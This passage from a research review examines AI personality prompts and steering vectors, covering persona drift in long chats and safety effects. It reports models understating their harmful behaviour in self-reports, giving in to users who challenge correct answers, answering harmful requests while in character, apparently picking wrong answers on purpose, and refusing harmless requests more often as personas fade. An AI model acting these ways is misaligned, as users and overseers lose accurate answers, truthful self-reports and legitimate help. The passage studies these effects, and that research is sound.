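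For sycophancy, the link between the models' questionnaire answers and their behaviour disappeared when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. When both were in the same conversation, the models were probably acting consistently with the answers still in their input. A bank's customers will never have the questionnaire in their conversations, so the test with separate conversations is more relevant. Personality prompts made the models' self-descriptions more consistent across conversations, but didn't make their behaviour match those descriptions.

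Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested models on everyday requests instead of laboratory tasks. They took 104 real questions, each with five possible replies, and used ratings from 681 people to link the replies to traits. They then calculated how likely each of eight open-weight models was to give each reply. On average, the trait rankings from two Big Five questionnaires correlated at 0.77 with each other, but at only 0.26 and 0.11 with the rankings from the replies. The correlations for single models are very noisy because each ranking covers only five traits. For Qwen3 235B, the ranking from the replies correlated at 0.90 with one questionnaire and 0.05 with the other.

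Song and colleagues also found a likely reason why models' questionnaire answers look so consistent. The wording of the statements makes it obvious which trait they measure, and post-trained models tend to give the socially desirable answer. When the researchers disguised the statements, the answers became less consistent.

Asking models directly how they would behave works no better. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the correlation between models' answers and their actual behaviour was 0.04. The models also understated their harmful behaviour, which makes self-reports especially unsuitable for safety testing. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that, for some traits, higher self-ratings generally went with less of the behaviour.

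These results are compatible with the strong correlation in the social media experiment. Extreme prompts create large differences that a questionnaire can easily detect. Without such prompts, most post-trained models describe themselves as agreeable and calm, so their scores differ too little to predict much.

### Prompts that changed choices

Some personality prompts change what a model chooses. Sakai and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. The models played ten-round games against simple programs, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move.

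With agreeableness at its minimum, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent. This was a poor strategy against tit-for-tat, where defecting every time earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points and cooperating every time earns 30. The personality prompt outweighed the models' instructions to score as many points as possible. With agreeableness at its maximum, GPT-4o cooperated more with opponents that took advantage of it and earned less than under any other personality, while GPT-5 was more selective. The other four traits had little effect on either model.

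However, the prompt described a maximally agreeable model as "highly cooperative and trusting", which almost names one of the game's two options, "Cooperate" and "Defect". A better test would describe the same situation without using either word.

The paper has since appeared in *Scientific Reports*. *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the paper found no clearly exploitative behaviour in the models, even with altered personalities. That is hard to reconcile with the minimum-agreeableness result, in which the models defected in every round against an opponent that always cooperated.

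Steering vectors also changed play in this game without putting the word "cooperative" in the prompt, so the effect on cooperation isn't just a matter of matching words in the prompt. In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025), an agreeableness vector raised the median rate of forgiveness from 0 to 0.75 and lowered retaliation from 1 to 0.25. It also made the steered player easier to exploit.

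*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* tested a less obvious link, between openness and gambling. The researchers, from NatWest and University College London, asked GPT-4o for the smallest sum of money it would accept instead of a gamble. From many such answers they estimated how much value the model placed on a gain of $x$ dollars:

$$v(x) = x^{a}$$

A lower $a$ means more caution. A model with an $a$ of 1 values a 50% chance of $100 at $50, while one with an $a$ of 0.88, the typical figure for people in a classic experiment, values it at about $45, leaving aside the way people misjudge probabilities.

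The researchers used the adjective method to set openness at different levels. In GPT-4o, the level correlated with $a$ at 0.63, so a more "open" model was more willing to gamble for gains. This is better evidence than the cooperation result, because openness goes with risk-taking in people too and adjectives such as "curious" and "creative" don't mention gambling. But no personality made GPT-4o value a gamble for gains at more than its average payout. In the older GPT-4-Turbo, the correlation was negative.

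A personality prompt seems most likely to change a choice when the description makes clear what such a character would do. A trusting, cooperative character would clearly cooperate, but it is much less clear that an agreeable character would abandon its view of a moral dilemma. This may be why Han and colleagues found so little effect.

### Do human traits fit language models?

Questionnaires may fail because they ask about human traits. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 statements about the habits of language models, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Answers from 25 models formed five new traits, which Contreras called responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

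The new questionnaire was highly consistent, but it was hardly any better at predicting behaviour. When 151 people rated samples of the models' replies, their ratings correlated with the models' self-ratings at only 0.09 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, although models that rated themselves as wordy didn't write noticeably more words. Tosato and colleagues adapted human questionnaires, for example by replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", but the answers were just as unstable.

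More suitable categories are therefore not enough to make self-reports trustworthy. But Contreras compared different models, and a questionnaire that ranks models badly might still detect a change within a single model.

A developer could reply that a control only has to predict behaviour, so it doesn't matter whether the personality categories fit the model. If the lowest agreeableness setting reliably makes GPT-5 defect, the setting is informative whether or not agreeableness is a real dimension of the model.

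The reply is right, but it means that every trait name is a prediction about behavior that someone has to test. People who choose "open" from a menu will expect the model to act as an open person would. The same kind of openness prompt made GPT-4o bolder and GPT-4-Turbo more cautious, so a label that is accurate for one model can mislead users of another.

### How to test a personality change

A bank that wants a more careful assistant might add a prompt for high conscientiousness. The assistant would probably then score much higher on a conscientiousness questionnaire. The bank would learn more by counting how often the assistant checks the account number before a transfer, with and without the prompt, in conversations that contain neither the questionnaire nor any reminder to be careful. It should also test a plain instruction to check account numbers, because if that works just as well,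 the personality prompt adds nothing to this task.

An assistant's advice isn't a reliable guide to its actions. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compared how models behave when they make their own decisions, give advice and carry out tasks. The correlation between a model's profiles in two of these settings averaged 0.76 but was sometimes only 0.37. A bank's assistant could recommend double-checking every transfer and then fail to do it. The bank can't just ask the assistant about its habits either. When *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models that carry out everyday tasks about theirs, the answers didn't reliably identify what the models most often did.

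People should score at least some of the results, because automated graders might confirm a change that customers would not notice. Contreras found that models' self-ratings for responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings from other language models, but at only 0.18 with ratings from people.

The bank should repeat the test with reworded requests and late in long conversations. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models kept describing themselves the same way while observers saw strongly marked personas fade, so a second questionnaire would have missed the change. The bank should also test behaviour that the prompt wasn't meant to affect, including truthfulness and refusals, as Fitz and colleagues did with safety benchmarks.

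## How steady is the effect across requests and long conversations?

A personality setting that works well on average may still have no effect on some requests, or the opposite of the intended effect, and it may wear off as a conversation goes on. Researchers have studied failures on individual requests mainly with steering vectors, and wearing off mainly with prompts.

### When steering works backwards

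Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure how much a vector's effect varies from one request to the next. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour, and two models that are now old, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each set they built a mean-difference vector. Every question had one answer that showed the behaviour, $y_+$, and one that didn't, $y_-$. They measured the model's preference as the difference between the two answers' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities:

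$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-)$$

They added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the values of $m$. The slope is the "steerability". It is positive when the vector works as intended and negative when the vector has the opposite effect.

Earlier studies had mostly reported averages. When Tan and colleagues calculated the slope for each question separately, they found some negative slopes for every behaviour. In several sets, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the questions.

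An average can easily hide this. Suppose a bank steers its assistant towards caution and tests it on four requests, each with a cautious and a careless answer. Without steering, the model favours neither answer, so $m$ is 0. The effects in this table are invented.

| Request | Change in $m$ | Probability of the cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Close an account | +3 | 50% to 95% |
| Raise a card limit | +2 | 50% to 88% |
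| Change an address | +1 | 50% to 73% |
| Send money urgently to a relative | −2 | 50% to 12% |

The average change is (3 + 2 + 1 − 2) / 4 = +1, and the average probability of a cautious answer rises from 50% to 67%. Both averages improve even though the vector makes the assistant far less cautious with the request most likely to involve fraud.

The share of negative slopes overstates how many answers would flip, because a small fall in $m$ won't change the answer if the model strongly prefers the cautious option. A vector that works backwards on half of the questions probably hasn't captured the behaviour, because a random direction would do about as well. Vectors with a clearly positive average but a sizeable minority of reversals are more dangerous, because a developer might use them.

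Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether the target answer was A or B, and "Yes" or "No" where that applied. The vectors still worked better when the target answer had a particular letter or word, and the letter that worked better differed between behaviours. In open-ended answers, accidental features such as length could have a similar effect.

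The vectors also had a weaker effect on average when the prompt changed. Tan and colleagues built them with a neutral prompt, then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that had worked well with the neutral prompt usually still worked, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. They tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is inconvenient for developers because they usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show.

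### What predicts an unreliable vector

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for warning signs of unreliable steering in the activations used to build the vectors, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 of these question sets. Steering reduced the model's preference for the target answer in about a third of all cases, ranging from 3% to 50% across sets.

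One warning sign is that the activation differences for individual pairs of examples point in different directions. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and two pairs gave differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average, the steering vector, would be (3, 0), which points in nearly the same direction as both (cosine similarity 0.95). If the differences were (1, 3) and (1, −3) instead, the large second numbers would cancel out and the average would be (1, 0), which is not close to the direction of either (cosine similarity 0.32).

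Cancellation also makes the vector short. In Braun's most steerable sets, the differences for individual pairs were about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable sets they were more than four times as long.

The other warning sign is overlap between the positive and negative examples along the steering vector. Braun measured this with the discriminability index and found that behaviours with less overlap were easier to steer. The index is the square root of twice the Fisher ratio, which Hoppe and colleagues use to choose a layer. Braun's finding gives their shortcut some support, although Braun compared different behaviours at one layer, not different layers.

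Both measures predicted a larger average effect and fewer reversals, where the vector pushes an answer the wrong way. Braun didn't normalise the vectors, so those built from consistent examples were longer and would have had more effect at the same strength anyway. Extra length can't by itself explain why there were fewer reversals, so the link with reversals is the stronger evidence.

Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent some behaviours. For example, caution about money might involve different changes inside the model from caution about medicine. If so, a fixed vector that averages the two would work well for neither.

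Better examples didn't solve the problem. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some of which included explicit instructions or sample answers. The vectors pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. But none of the seven was clearly best, and the same behaviours tended to remain hard to steer. This suggests that the difficulty lies partly in how the model represents the behaviour. Showing that the representation is curved or split would take a comparison with a more flexible steering method.

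Braun also found that trained classifiers could completely separate the examples even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. This is weak evidence that a better steering direction exists, because Llama-2-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions and a classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points in a space that large, however they are labelled.

The warning signs also appear in newer models. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 38 question sets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

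$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

The ratio divides the squared length of the steering vector $\mu$ by the total variance within the positive and negative examples. It correlated with steerability at 0.76, so it accounts for a little over half of the variation in steerability. In simulated data, where the true direction of the behaviour was known, a high ratio also meant that the mean difference was close to that direction.

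A developer can therefore calculate this ratio before steering anything and discard the least promising vectors. But the ratio predicts a vector's average effect on a behaviour, not which requests it will backfire on. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested only multiple-choice answers, as did Tan and colleagues and Braun.

The layers above the point of steering may also cause reversals. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) identifies directions in which a small push has a large effect that varies erratically between inputs. Steering with only the part of a vector that lay along these directions reversed the behaviour in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer, and between 53% and 100% of inputs moved the wrong way. A strong response to steering is therefore not necessarily reliable, so choosing layers by their sensitivity, as Bhandari and colleagues do, calls for caution.

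All these experiments concern steering vectors, so they don't show whether a plain instruction would backfire less often.

### How assigned personas fade

In *Persistent Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested how personas hold up over conversations of more than 100 rounds. They gave seven models, including Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, system prompts for eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000 and Michael Scott. The user interviewed the character about itself in some conversations and asked for ordinary help, such as a travel plan or a shortbread recipe, in others.

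The researchers saved each 100-round conversation, cut it off at ten points between the beginning and the end, and asked the same test questions at each cut. Holding a new conversation for every question would have cost too much. Because the questions are the same at each cut, any change in the answers comes from the preceding text.

The models gradually lost the character's knowledge and style, and broke character more often, for example by calling themselves language models. This happened faster when the user wanted ordinary help. The models were returning to their default manner rather than becoming erratic. Their Big Five profiles moved away from the characters' and towards those of the same models without a persona. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished the persona's answers from ordinary ones had fallen by 41%.

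The persona faded in all the models, though less in the larger ones. The models had not run out of room for the system prompt, because even the longest conversations fit comfortably within the text each model can process at once.

Models with personas refused more harmful requests as conversations went on and the personas faded. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill a python script?" At the start, models with a persona answered more of the harmful requests than models without one, and also refused more of the harmless ones. Over time, they came closer to their default behaviour. Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, at first answered a question about killing someone painfully, but refused after 102 rounds.

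In the interview conversations, the models also refused harmless requests more often over time. Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, initially gave advice on staging a massacre for a television show but later refused. The models got better at refusing harmful requests as their personas faded, so a developer who preserved the persona might also preserve its early willingness to answer those requests.

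These conversations are a stress test, longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a collection of real chats. The characters are also theatrical, and a persona closer to the model's default, such as a friendly bank assistant, would have fewer distinctive traits to lose.

### Drift in long coding sessions

A model's default Assistant persona can also change during a conversation, even if nobody has assigned it another one. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in 57 long sessions from people using Claude Code and Codex CLI, tools in which a model edits files and runs commands. Their main comparison used one Claude Code session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 model steps. They copied the conversation at 12 points, gave the copies to 23 models from ten organisations, and asked them off-topic questions such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?"

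A model might disclaim any preference in a fresh chat but choose Python after hours of debugging. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). As a control, each model also answered after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure:

$$\text{drift gap} = \text{score after filler} - \text{score after the real session}$$

The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. It reached 0.83 in Claude Haiku 4.5 but was −0.05 in Claude Opus 4.1. Simple factual questions, such as 7 times 8, showed no gap in 21 of the 22 models that answered them, so the session hadn't just made the models worse at answering questions.

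There are two reasons to be cautious about the main figure. Most of the models came from other companies and were continuing a transcript that Claude had written, so they may have been copying Claude's manner. The size of the gap also depends on the judge. When Ding and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the main judge's scores gave an average gap of 0.17, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, and their combined estimate was 0.04.

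The judges agreed more about which models drifted most. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues added newer models and found a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6, so newer models are evidently not all steadier.

Drift was present at the first checkpoint in the 57 sessions and declined slightly afterwards. It also persisted after compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a session with a summary. The gap changed by an average of −0.03 across 169 compactions. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), by contrast, found coding conversations generally stable, but it measured drift in the models' activations rather than in their answers to off-topic questions.

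Naming a favourite programming language does no harm, but breaking a format instruction can when software runs the output directly. In a test that required a single command with no other text, four older Claude models complied less often after real sessions than after filler, by 18 to 53 percentage points. Newer models often had little trouble with strict formats. When a model was continuing the same coding task, the real session helped it use its tools correctly, because the text contained the relevant file names and error messages. Deleting the conversation to restore the persona would therefore also delete useful information.

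### Why personas fade

The most common explanation is that the model pays less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from earlier tokens. When the model processes a new token, it gives every token $j$ in the conversation a relevance score $z_j$ and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The share that goes to the system prompt $S$ is:

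$$A_S = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Attention is divided among all the tokens in a conversation, so the system prompt's share tends to shrink as the conversation grows. If all tokens had equal scores, a 200-token system prompt would receive 20% of the attention in a 1,000-token conversation and 0.4% in a 50,000-token one. Real models give some tokens much higher scores than others, so these figures are illustrations of the trend, not measurements.

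*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) traces this explanation to Li and colleagues (2024), who found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. *Rhea* (2025) adds that early mistakes can spread through later replies and that a model's focus can shift from standing instructions to the latest topic.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest dilution of the persona prompt only as a possible cause, and Leins and colleagues didn't measure attention either. Length can't be the whole explanation, because personas faded faster in conversations about ordinary tasks even after Luz de Araujo and colleagues accounted for the number of tokens, and real coding sessions changed the models' manner more than filler of the same length did.

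Imitation fits those results better, since a model continues the whole text of a conversation, including its own earlier replies. If a model playing HAL 9000 has just written three ordinary recipes, the most natural continuation is another ordinary recipe. Ding and colleagues found that shuffled or unrelated coding sessions caused about as much drift as the real one, so the kind of text seems to matter more than the specific conversation.

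A conversation partner's style can also change a model's style. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. Each model developed a recognisable style when it debated a copy of itself, and when two different models debated, each shifted towards the other's style. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A person asking for a recipe may have less effect than another model arguing at length.

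Training also gives models a default manner to return to. Leins and colleagues suggest that a model's habit of giving agreeable answers may pull it away from less desirable personas, but they didn't test this.

### Repeating the persona

The obvious remedy is to remind the model of its persona. Leins and colleagues compared several ways of doing so in 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with ADHD who was telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, and after every fourth turn the same four models rated the student's symptoms on an 18-item clinical scale from 0 to 54.

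Some conversations included three reminders on a fixed schedule. Others included one whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. The reminder was either the full persona prompt or two sentences telling the model to remember it. In another condition, a separate model compared the recent ratings with the first ones and wrote a short instruction about the symptoms that had changed. Each message applied only to the next reply.

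| Reminder | Timing | Final score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 7.6 | n/a |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | After drift | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | After drift | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific behaviours | After drift | 18.9 | 87% |

Average scores started between 26 and 28, so every persona faded considerably, even those given the best reminders. Some of the decline may be normal for a conversation, because a student who has already described forgetting the homework has little reason to mention it again.

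Waiting for drift before sending a reminder had no clear overall advantage over a fixed schedule, and it typically took four or five fixed-text reminders, compared with three on the schedule. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than the two-sentence reminder, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when Leins and colleagues analysed the stronger and milder ADHD personas separately. The benefit of a reminder was also brief. On the fixed schedule, scores stayed roughly level across intervals with a reminder and fell by about five points across intervals without one.

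The 87% figure is the least certain. The instructions addressed the same 18 items that the judges used for scoring, so the model may have matched those items without becoming a more convincing student. This condition also used an extra model and recent ratings, and the experiment can't separate their effects from the effect of the more specific wording.

Unlike Leins and colleagues, Ding and colleagues compared their reminder with placebos, which were similar interruptions with no persona in them. In about 78 tokens, they reminded the model that it was an AI without aesthetic preferences and then demonstrated a short, plain answer. The placebos had the same structure but covered unrelated matters such as unit conversion. With Claude Sonnet 5, the average score was 1.54 with no reminder, 1.90 to 2.16 with the placebos and 2.91 with the real reminder. Between a quarter and almost half of the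 improvement therefore came from the structured interruption, regardless of its content.

The rest is also hard to interpret, because telling a model that it has no aesthetic preferences nearly gives it the answer to a question about the most beautiful kind of code. On four formatting tasks that the reminder didn't mention, the model succeeded 82% of the time with no reminder, 90% with the real one and 89% with a placebo, so the persona content made almost no difference there.

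The position of a reminder may also matter. In four Claude models, the reminder given as a recent exchange with the user worked better than similar identity text in the system prompt, by 0.15 to 0.43 points.

Ding and colleagues tried steering along one direction, but it didn't restore the assistant-like scores, even though software can add a steering vector at every token however long the conversation becomes.

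### What single-turn tests miss

Single-turn tests show a prompted persona near its strongest. A more realistic test for a bank's assistant would cut off saved customer conversations at several lengths and add the same requests at each cut, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues did. The conversations should be about ordinary banking, because interviewing the assistant about its personality would probably make the persona look more durable than it is. If longer conversations bring the answers closer to those the model gives without the personality prompt, the persona is fading.

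Safety tests that check only a model's first reply can overstate or understate how often it fails later in a conversation. In the experiments with fictional characters, the models answered harmful requests less often later on than in their first reply. In the interview conversations, they also refused harmless requests more often as the conversation went on.

A developer using a steering vector should record the change for each request as well as the average, and test enough requests to catch rare reversals. If the effect reverses on 5% of requests, a test of 20 random requests has a 36% chance of missing the problem, since $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. With 60 requests, the chance falls to about 5%.

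## Do personality prompts change safety as well as style?

A personality prompt can change how truthfully a model answers, how easily it gives in to a user and how it judges moral questions. The size of the effect varies widely between models, and some prompts improve scores on these measures. It is less clear whether personality prompts make models more willing to carry out harmful requests, because the broadest experiment on the subject didn't test that.

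In 2023, Deshpande and colleagues reported that a persona could make ChatGPT's language more toxic. In 2025, Fitz and colleagues adjusted the Big Five personality traits and measured the effects on tests of knowledge and safety.

### How the experiment worked

Fitz and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-4-Maverick, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They wrote personality prompts with the adjective method and set each trait to low, medium or high. The low and high prompts put "extremely" before every adjective, while the medium prompts described the model as neither one adjective nor its opposite.

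That gave 15 prompts for single traits. Another prompt set all five traits to medium, and two others combined traits that psychologists associate with the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people).

With each prompt, the models took TruthfulQA, the five parts of ETHICS, the sycophancy test and MMLU, the test of general knowledge. They also took WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems.

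The models filled in personality questionnaires as a check, and the scores moved as intended. GPT-4.1 scored 4.05 out of 5 for conscientiousness at baseline, 1.10 with the low prompt, 3.00 with the medium one and 5.00 with the high one.

### Low conscientiousness hurt some models far more than others

The table shows the percentage of correct answers at baseline and with the low-conscientiousness prompt.

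| Model | TruthfulQA | Commonsense morality (part of ETHICS) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.2 → 44.4 | 71.4 → 38.7 | 84.6 → 67.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 71.5 → 43.3 | 67.0 → 45.2 | 77.8 → 69.8 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 77.2 → 65.0 | 64.9 → 60.1 | 89.0 → 86.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.1 → 72.9 | 71.5 → 67.0 | 89.4 → 88.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.6 → 50.6 | 63.0 → 51.3 | 63.5 → 58.9 |

In Fitz and colleagues' detailed results, GPT-4.1 lost 26 to 39 percentage points on TruthfulQA and every part of ETHICS, while Llama-4-Maverick lost at most 12.2 points on these tests. Their statement that all three models in their main discussion lost 20 to 40 points on safety tasks is therefore supported for GPT-4.1, only partly supported for Llama-3-70B, and not supported for Llama-4-Maverick.

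GPT-4.1 also became much easier to sway. When the researchers told it that its answer was wrong, it changed the answer in 9.5% of cases at baseline and in 98.8% with the low-conscientiousness prompt. About a third of its first answers under that prompt were wrong, so some of the changes were corrections, but most were not.

Fitz and colleagues suggest that more capable models may react more strongly because they are better at playing a role. Capability can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4-Maverick both had higher MMLU scores than GPT-4.1 at baseline and changed much less.

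High extraversion had a smaller but more consistent effect. It lowered TruthfulQA scores by 4.6 points in GPT-4.1, 6.8 in Llama-4-Maverick and 9.4 in Llama-3-70B, while MMLU scores fell by no more than 2 points in any model. Fitz and colleagues compare this to human extraverts, who may be more willing to deceive people to make a good impression. A simpler explanation may be that striking answers suit a bold, cheerful character, and in TruthfulQA the striking answer is often a popular myth.

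High neuroticism lowered the commonsense morality score by 10.5 points in Llama-3-70B but by only 1.9 in GPT-4.1.

### Is personality separate from ability?

Fitz and colleagues argue that personality is largely independent of ability. If so, someone could use a prompt to make a model less ethical without making it less competent, and a test of general knowledge would not detect the change.

One of the combined profiles fits this claim well. With agreeableness and conscientiousness set to low and neuroticism set to high, GPT-4.1's score for commonsense morality fell by 26.4 points, while its MMLU score fell by only 0.5. Llama-3-70B's scores fell by 22.0 and 2.9 points, respectively.

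However, GPT-4.1's only large drop on ETHICS was in commonsense morality. Its scores on the other four parts fell by 0.1 to 6.4 points. Low agreeableness probably explains most of the drop in commonsense morality, because on its own it lowered that score by 30.1 points. It lowered the same score by at least 20 points in all five models, the most consistent large effect in the experiment. This is unsurprising, since the low-agreeableness prompt includes the word "immoral".

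Prompting GPT-4.1 for low conscientiousness also lowered its MMLU score by 16.8 points. Fitz and colleagues mention this exception in their discussion, but still conclude that changing conscientiousness can move safety scores by 20 to 40 points "while leaving raw capability largely intact".

A low conscientiousness score on the questionnaire doesn't by itself explain the drop in MMLU score. The other combined profile set agreeableness and conscientiousness to low and extraversion to high. With this profile, GPT-4.1 scored 1.17 for conscientiousness, almost the same as the 1.10 it scored with the low-conscientiousness prompt alone, yet its MMLU score fell by only 0.9 points. Perhaps a prompt that describes only carelessness works as an instruction to answer carelessly, and adding other traits weakens that instruction.

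### What the test scores can't show

A multiple-choice question about ethics measures whether a model picks the right judgement, not whether it would refuse to help someone do wrong. A model could decline to plan a burglary even after calling theft acceptable in a quiz, or help despite having condemned it. A disagreeable character might even refuse more requests of every kind. Fitz and colleagues measured no attack success rates, so their results provide little evidence about whether personality prompts make refusals more or less likely.

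WMDP scores are also hard to interpret as a measure of safety. GPT-4.1's score on the biology questions fell from 86.0% to 70.4% with the low-conscientiousness prompt, and Fitz and colleagues include WMDP among the safety-relevant scores that dropped. But WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons, so a lower score would normally suggest a safer model. Here the model still had the knowledge, because the prompt didn't change its weights, and a different prompt would bring the correct answers back. The result matters more to people who test models for dangerous knowledge, since a careless persona could make a model look less dangerous than it is.

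The low scores may also reflect obedience, since a model told to be "extremely negligent" is following instructions when it gives bad answers. The commonsense morality scores are some evidence for this. Guessing would get about 50% on those two-choice questions, but GPT-4.1 got 38.7%, and carelessness alone shouldn't push a score below chance. Either the model deliberately chose wrong answers to stay in character, or many of its answers were in a form that the software couldn't score.

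A false answer misleads the user even if the model gave it only because the prompt told it to, but the reason affects how to fix the problem. If the model is only following an instruction to be careless, a higher-priority instruction to be accurate might be enough to correct it. Comparing the personality prompt with a plain request for wrong answers would help to show whether the model is only following instructions.

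Few companies would describe their assistant as extremely negligent. The experiment tested no descriptions between neutral and extreme, so it doesn't show what a milder one such as "laid-back" would do.

Fitz and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They mostly varied one trait at a time, although traits interact, and the human Big Five may not be the right dimensions for a language model. They didn't fully separate personality's effect on safety from its effect on ability. They also warn that small changes in wording can change performance a lot.

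They did test the last of these by rewriting the conscientiousness prompts in poetic, academic and childlike styles, reordering the adjectives, changing the closing instructions and adding randomness to the models' choice of words. Across these variations, the average gap between high and low conscientiousness was 13.5 points on TruthfulQA, 14.3 on commonsense morality and 4.0 on MMLU. The effect therefore persists when the prompts are reworded, but its size varies a good deal. On TruthfulQA, the gap was 13.1 points in one set of results and 33.4 in another, compared with 38.8 for GPT-4.1 with the main prompts.

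### Prompts that improved the scores

Setting all five traits to medium raised TruthfulQA scores in every model, with gains ranging from 1.9 points in DeepSeek-V3 to 12.1 in Llama-3-8B. It also made every model less likely to abandon an answer when challenged, and GPT-4.1's rate of doing so fell from 9.5% to 1.7%. MMLU scores fell by less than 2 points.

However, scores on the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, which involves picking the more pleasant of two situations, fell slightly in all five models. The gain on TruthfulQA may also depend on the test, because a character with no strong traits may favour the duller answer, which is often the true one.

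A high-conscientiousness prompt gave less consistent results. It raised scores on questions about duties by 3.5 points in GPT-4.1 and 6.9 in Llama-3-70B, but lowered them by 5.8 points in Llama-4-Maverick, which also lost 8.2 points on questions about justice. Fitz and colleagues recommend high conscientiousness as part of a default system prompt, but these results give a company using Llama-4-Maverick a reason not to follow that advice.

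The neutral prompt also raised GPT-4.1's psychopathy score from 1.33 to 2.78 out of 5, even though the model became more truthful. A model that describes itself as neutral tends to rate statements near the middle of the scale, including statements that most models firmly reject.

### Warm and agreeable prompts in other studies

Other researchers have since tested related prompts, but mostly on small or older models and without repeating the Big Five experiment on the leading models of 2026. Many study warmth, which companies are far more likely to ask for than negligence.

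In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), warm system prompts made Llama-70B and Qwen-32B less accurate. When users stated a false belief, error rates rose by up to 12 percentage points in Llama and 14 in Qwen, though the effect varied between tests. In the main experiment, which used fine-tuning instead of prompts, the warm versions of five models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average, but refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

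Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth causes the drop in reliability seen in models fine-tuned to be warm. They fine-tuned models on similar conversations without adding warmth, and reliability often fell just as much. As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues had instead trained two models to be cold, and those stayed about as reliable as before. Prompts leave the weights unchanged, so they avoid any loss of reliability caused by fine-tuning itself.

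Shi and colleagues also compared eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows three of them. The minimal prompt asks for direct, concise answers without emotional language, and the accuracy-first prompt allows warmth only where it doesn't affect correctness. An answer to one of the 700 risky requests counts as a safe response if GPT-4o judged the answer harmless. MedQA tests medical knowledge.

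| Model | Prompt | Safe responses | TruthfulQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Minimal | 77.1% | 82.0% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Extremely warm | 88.3% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Accuracy first | 85.9% | 85.3% | 76.6% |
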